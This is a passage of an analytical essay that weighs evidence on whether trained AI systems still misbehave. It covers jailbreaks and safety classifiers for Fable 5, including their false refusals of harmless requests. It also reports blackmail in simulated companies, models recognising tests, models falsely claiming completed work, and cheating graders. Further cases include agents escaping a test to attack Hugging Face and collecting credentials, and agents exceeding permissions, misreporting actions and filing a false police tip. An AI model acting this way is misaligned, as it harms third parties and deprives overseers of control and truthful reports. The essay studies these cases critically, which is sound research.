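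Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had reported the jailbreak. In one case the model had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic said that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests.

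The government lifted the controls on June 30, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* says the decision followed the company's new safeguards. Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the jailbreak as minor. Anthropic says researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

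If Anthropic's account is right, the government withdrew a model over a jailbreak that gave an attacker almost nothing new. Anthropic and several partners have since drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher the further it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, the more tasks it works for, the less effort it takes to use and the easier it is to find. A jailbreak that uncovered the serious Log4Shell software flaw in 2021, before other tools could, would have rated as severe, but it would rate zero today because every security scanner now detects that flaw.

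The episode also shows that classifiers can block honest users' requests. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to catch more of the dangerous ones. Breaking into a computer network, for example, may be a crime or a security test that the owner has paid for, and the classifier can't detect whether the owner authorised it. Anthropic later retrained the model's biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests.

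### Models that anyone can download

These protections all fail if users can run an open model themselves. Users can leave out the classifiers and cheaply remove the model's trained refusals, and the developer can't patch a copy on somebody else's computer. In a talk, Davies described open models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

Researchers have had some early success removing dangerous material from training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. Such filtering would hold up better after publication than a trained refusal, but the UK AI Security Institute considers it unclear how precisely or effectively it works in practice.

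The institute also cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that continues, safeguards on a closed model can delay the spread of a dangerous ability only by months. The institute still thinks the delay is valuable because it leaves time for the kind of preparation that Narayanan and colleagues called for.

### A safer product or a better model?

If classifiers eventually stopped every jailbreak of closed models, the products would be safer, but the underlying models might be just as likely to help with a nerve agent as before. Anthropic drew this distinction when a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek that nearly all language models had long been vulnerable to being coaxed past their refusals. The spokesperson said the company's strongest protections were separate classifiers, which the researcher had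 not shown he could bypass.

A pessimist can take that answer as a concession, because a company that needs a second model to enforce the rule against helping with serious harm has not shown that the first one learned it. The 2026 essay on inner misalignment counted a fix found after years of trial and error as weak evidence that alignment is easy, and a filter is weaker evidence than that. The filter also checks only for the kinds of content its developer chose. It would block a weapons recipe, but it was not designed to detect a model quietly doing its job badly.

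The pessimists can't dismiss classifiers altogether, though. The essay's author insisted that people need the whole system to be safe, whichever persona is speaking. A classifier is part of that system and doesn't depend on the persona, so by that standard a good classifier is real progress against misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they recommended a defence outside the model. The success of classifiers supports them, and so do the false alarms from Fable 5's classifiers, which are the kind of error they predicted for any system that has to judge a request without knowing who is asking or why. Pope's argument also allows for filters. If good values don't require perfect resistance to attack, a model that needs a filter might still have good values.

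The latest classifiers are also less separate from the model than people in this debate assume. The probe in Anthropic's final design works only because the chatbot's activations contain information about whether a conversation is harmful. In one test on recorded jailbreak attempts, the best version of the probe missed about 1.4%. Like the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found, this somewhat supports the essay's claim that models recognise the harm during a jailbreak, though again the model may not use the signal. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using the classifier's signals to influence which words the chatbot chooses, or training the model itself to resist some of these attacks. If the trained model then refused new kinds of jailbreak with the classifier switched off, that would be evidence about the model as well as the product.

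## Whether chatbots still misbehave without being provoked

A safeguard classifier blocks forbidden content that somebody asks for, but it doesn't stop a chatbot from turning on a user who only wanted to know when a film was showing, as Sydney did. The misuse reading doesn't cover that case either, because it applies only to harm that a person intends to cause. Models with fuller training should have stopped misbehaving this way if Sydney was just one careless release, but continued in some form if it was the first of a kind. For each later case, it matters whether a user pushed for the behaviour, whether the model had received full safety training, and whether the developer managed to fix it.

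### GPT-4o's flattery

After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model offered in ChatGPT, in late April 2025, the chatbot began flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users had not tricked it into this, and OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage such behaviour.

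OpenAI had trained GPT-4o with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so too little training can't explain its flattery. The company combines several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, so these ratings can reward flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Sydney, by contrast, probably had too little of this kind of training.

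Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, while this failure involved no misuse. Microsoft had made a similar mistake with Bing, when it too was reassured by users' thumbs-up ratings.

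OpenAI changed the system prompt on the Sunday after the launch and on Monday began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. That was fast, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a few days were enough for the update to reach many of them. Reversing the update also doesn't show that a developer can train a model on users' approval without teaching it to flatter them.

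Chatbots that go along with a user's delusions remained a problem. MIRI cites a 2026 estimate that about 76,000 conversations a day have the potential to severely distort someone's sense of reality. MIRI doesn't give the total number of conversations, so the figure shows that the problem is large but not how often a typical user would encounter it.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

The "MechaHitler" episode of July 2025 looks more like the Sydney episode, since Grok took on a hostile persona in public. Elon Musk later said that Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated", which suggests that users provoked some of the posts. xAI had also instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, which encouraged such posts, though nothing in the instruction called for antisemitism.

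It is unclear how much safety training Grok had received, so the case has the same weakness as evidence that Sydney does. Changing the system prompt did not fully fix the problem. Grok sometimes answered as if it were Musk, and xAI eventually instructed it not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said on controversial topics. MIRI calls this an awkward patch, but it may have prevented the kind of loop in which Bing searched the web, found reports about Sydney and continued in character.

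### Blackmail in simulated companies

Other evidence from 2025 came from laboratory experiments. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) describes how Anthropic had leading models work inside simulated companies as agents, which take actions with software tools, and gave them control of an email account. The researchers then created a conflict by either threatening to replace the model or giving it a goal that clashed with the company's plans.

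MIRI quotes a study in which models from every developer included turned, in at least some cases, to acts such as blackmail or leaking secrets to a competitor. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to take actions that would lead to someone's death. Their written reasoning led up to this behavior, so it was not accidental.

The models were commercial products with ordinary safety training, and nobody told them to blackmail anyone. But the researchers designed the scenarios so that harm was the only way to avoid replacement or reach the goal, and they called the lethal scenario an "artificial setup". Critics can fairly object that this is contrived. A threatened AI that happens to find material for blackmail is a familiar start to a thriller, and a model may simply be continuing the story.

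The objection limits what the experiments can show about frequency. Models from every developer misbehaved at least sometimes, but that could mean one run in a thousand or nearly all of them. Even a high rate in such a scenario would not show how often similar scenarios arise in real offices. The experiments are better evidence against the belief that ordinary safety training rules out such behaviour. A company that deploys thousands of agents will eventually put some of them in strange situations without meaning to.

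It is also hard to tell from tests of this kind whether a developer has fixed the problem. MIRI cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues, which found that models can recognise a test and behave innocently to pass it. A model that recognises a test might instead play the role it thinks the researchers want. Either way, the result is weaker evidence of how the model would behave in real use.

### Greenblatt and the system cards

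In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 for ordinary programming and research. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down problems.

A model ran a script to set up new computers and told Greenblatt that the job was done, even though the script had reported errors. He found out only when he tried to use the machines, and when he asked, the model readily acknowledged that the script had failed. In another setup, he allowed a model to stop only after it printed a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task, and it sometimes printed the statement when this was false. Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but the first copy's glowing write-ups sometimes misled the reviewer. On some very hard tasks that offered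 an easy way to cheat, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

Greenblatt thinks the models have learned a jumble of habits that make their work look successful, because training on hard-to-check tasks rewards whatever convinces the grader. He doesn't think they are sabotaging his work or pursuing a coherent hidden goal. If he is right, the cause is much like that of GPT-4o's flattery, except that GPT-4o was rewarded for pleasing users rather than for convincing a grader.

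Developers describe their models more favourably in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and risks. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Greenblatt quotes, Anthropic called it "the best-aligned model that we have released to date by a significant margin". Greenblatt, who had not used Mythos and was guessing from the card, doubted that it was a huge improvement. Anthropic reported that Mythos still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to. Greenblatt considered this similar to earlier models, though Anthropic reported 35% for Opus 4.5, which would make 20% a real improvement if the two tests were comparable.

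He offers several explanations for the gap between the cards and his experience. His use is unusual, Anthropic may have tuned its models to the measures it reports, and a company has commercial reasons to play down faults. He also points out that models misbehave mostly on tasks at the limit of their ability. Fixed tests get easier as models improve, so a new model can do better on every test and still mislead people who give it harder work.

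The two sides contradict each other less than they seem to. Anthropic claims that the model was better than its predecessors, which could be true even if the model was untrustworthy. Greenblatt's evidence is mostly one heavy user's experience, and he often couldn't tell dishonesty from incompetence. But he made testable forecasts, giving about a 70% chance that these exact problems would be greatly reduced within a year and 45% that they would be virtually gone. He expected similar behaviour to persist on work where even experts disagree about what is good. An appendix to *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* calls that future "Slopolis", a regime in which very capable AIs do sloppy work and make it look good.

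### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. According to Greenblatt's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had cooperated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

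No person directed the attack. The most common goal stated in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. According to OpenAI, most of them already had the right answer by cheating but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. They therefore broke into another company's computers for no gain in score. This is close to what Greenblatt had described that spring, but the agents were far more capable and the victims were real. He and his fellow investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, though they tried hard to deceive the scorer.

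OpenAI traced part of the problem to a training run that contributed to the main model. During that run, agents increasingly probed systems they were not supposed to touch, and the training reinforced this. The test made the problem worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up.

The case only partly tests full safety training. The main model was an internal one that OpenAI never meant to release, and it lacked many of the safeguards the company uses in its products. In a later OpenAI test, adding ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software could cut the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This supports the view that such failures come from careless handling. But roughly 5% of the activity came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that outside testers had also examined. And even where the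 added safeguards worked, they were suppressing a tendency that training had not prevented.

OpenAI had been careless. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of tests. One team had noticed some of this behavior in late May. Microsoft had also received complaints about Sydney months before it launched Bing. In both cases, a developer overlooked warnings that a model was already behaving in unintended ways, so carelessness and misalignment are compatible explanations.

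OpenAI caught the next problem earlier. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model exceeded its authorisation and misreported its actions in internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had also become better at finishing its work. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). Training models not to stop early, the habit that annoyed Greenblatt, may therefore make them more likely to exceed their permissions. OpenAI evidently thinks more training can solve this, since it plans to keep the same base model and reward the correct behaviour (Engadget, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive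 behavior*).

The UK's AI Security Institute found a related tendency in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, it carried out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which faced a smaller set of tests. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that the institute ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and that the model may have suspected it was in a simulation. Even so, it sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and then took it. Garriga-Alonso had attributed much misbehaviour to models misjudging what people wanted, but that doesn't explain cases where the model correctly recognised that an action was forbidden.

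Anthropic has had the same problem as OpenAI. In August the institute reported unauthorised actions by Anthropic's agents, including attempts to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*). On October 9, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had, among other things, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder (Cross, 2026, *AI Agents Filed False Murder Tip, Broke Rules*).

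Another October case is more ambiguous because people did push the agents. A research company, Trajectory Labs, gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up, and the agents tried to get confidential data from a real website. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian-language account, notes that nobody told them to break in. The company said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which the website's owner could not confirm. Telling an agent to persist is a fairly ordinary request, so this was a much milder provocation than a jailbreak.

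### Whether writing about Sydney creates more Sydneys

Branwen suggested in 2023 that Sydney would persist after Bing Chat, because later models would learn the character from articles, posts and screenshots in their training text and might adopt it. About a year and a half later, he wrote that Sydney-like personas had appeared in other models, including Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Microsoft's Copilot, and that some of them made manipulative threats.

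Text about Sydney could plausibly lead later chatbots to act like it, because the work of Vetter and colleagues suggests that base models learn characters, including villains, from their training text. But people were writing about hostile machines long before Sydney. Copilot is also a poor independent case, since it grew out of Bing Chat and Microsoft could have carried over data or instructions. If more text about Sydney made chatbots more hostile, hostile chatbots should have become more common as that text accumulated. They seem to have become rarer, so later training must at least outweigh the effect.

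There is better evidence that models imitate bad behaviour they encounter while working. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated because its next step would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a deadline, and the first continued. But some agents read the same messages and refused to take part, so exposure alone did not determine what they did.

In a case disclosed in November 2026, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but it never ran them. OpenAI thought this might come from training its models to resist prompt injection but was uncertain, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. If that is the cause, training meant to protect a model from attacks also taught it something about carrying them out. Developers would then have to worry about their own training examples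 at least as much as about old articles on Sydney.

Researchers could test Branwen's idea directly by training two models on the same text, except that reports of misbehaving AI would be left out for one of them. They would then give both models the same safety training and compare how they behave when a conversation goes badly. To find out whether Sydney in particular matters, they could leave out only the text about Sydney.

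### From hostile chatbots to disobedient agents

| Case | Did someone push for it? | Full safety training? | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney, 2023 | Sometimes | Probably not | At first only by limiting conversations |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes, by undoing the update |
| Grok's posts, 2025 | Partly | Unclear | Partly, by new instructions |
| Blackmail experiments, 2025 | Researchers made harm the only way to succeed | Yes | Hard to tell, since models may recognise tests |
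| Overselling in everyday work, 2026 | No | Yes | Partly |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | No, but many tasks may have been impossible | Unclear for the main model | Work under way |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | No | Presumably, as OpenAI had planned to release it | Not released |

Sydney's open hostility to its users seems to have resulted from one careless release. None of the later cases in the table involves a well-trained chatbot that began threatening its user. The table is weaker evidence than a count of such incidents would be, but nobody publishes a count, and rude chatbots are no longer news. However, models with much more training have continued to do things that neither their developers nor their users wanted.

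The main worry has moved from what chatbots say to what agents do without permission. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that US banks are now restricting which systems their own agents can reach and how long they can keep working. A survey that Cross cites found that nearly half of security and technology professionals had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year. That figure may overstate the problem, because the survey came from a security company and counted suspected incidents as well as confirmed ones.

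Each camp predicted only part of this. Narayanan and colleagues were right that RLHF can make chatbots tolerable for ordinary users, and they had warned that technical fixes alone would probably not prevent accidents with autonomous agents. Karnofsky was right that Bing would become less weird and that this might be falsely reassuring. The evidence from chatbots counts against Hubinger's idea that hostility would be harder to remove from larger models. The rise in unauthorised attacks from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra fits it better, though those models differ in more than size.

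The pessimists who came closest to being right expected RLHF to break down in systems that pursue goals over many steps. One of Pope's commenters had argued that an agent would look for ways around restrictions that obstructed its goal, and the agents of July 2026 did. However, their goal was to pass the test they had been given, and they discussed their cheating openly in reasoning that investigators could read, whereas Yudkowsky and Samin fear systems that patiently pursue hidden aims. In a discussion of *It's really difficult to get AIs to be dishonest or evil*, one commenter observed that a system can seek power without thinking about it, just as a chess program can play an endgame without the concept of one. Some of the July agents did begin collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Even an investigator who knew the field well was surprised, as the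 title of Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* shows.

Branwen had predicted that companies would dismiss any warning shot as a minor bug, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", paused some of its training and delayed its largest planned run. Whether it keeps treating the incident as a warning will depend partly on what investigators find. METR wants independent researchers to establish which safeguards were active in such incidents, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

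The case that carelessness causes the misbehavior would be much stronger if developers corrected the rewards they had blamed for it, and the new models then stayed within their permissions on unfamiliar, impossible tasks with the product safeguards turned off. It would be weaker if released models kept going beyond clear instructions for ordinary users even with every safeguard running. The pessimists' more serious claim needs different evidence, such as an agent that hides its actions from people across unrelated tasks, for a purpose that none of those tasks gave it.
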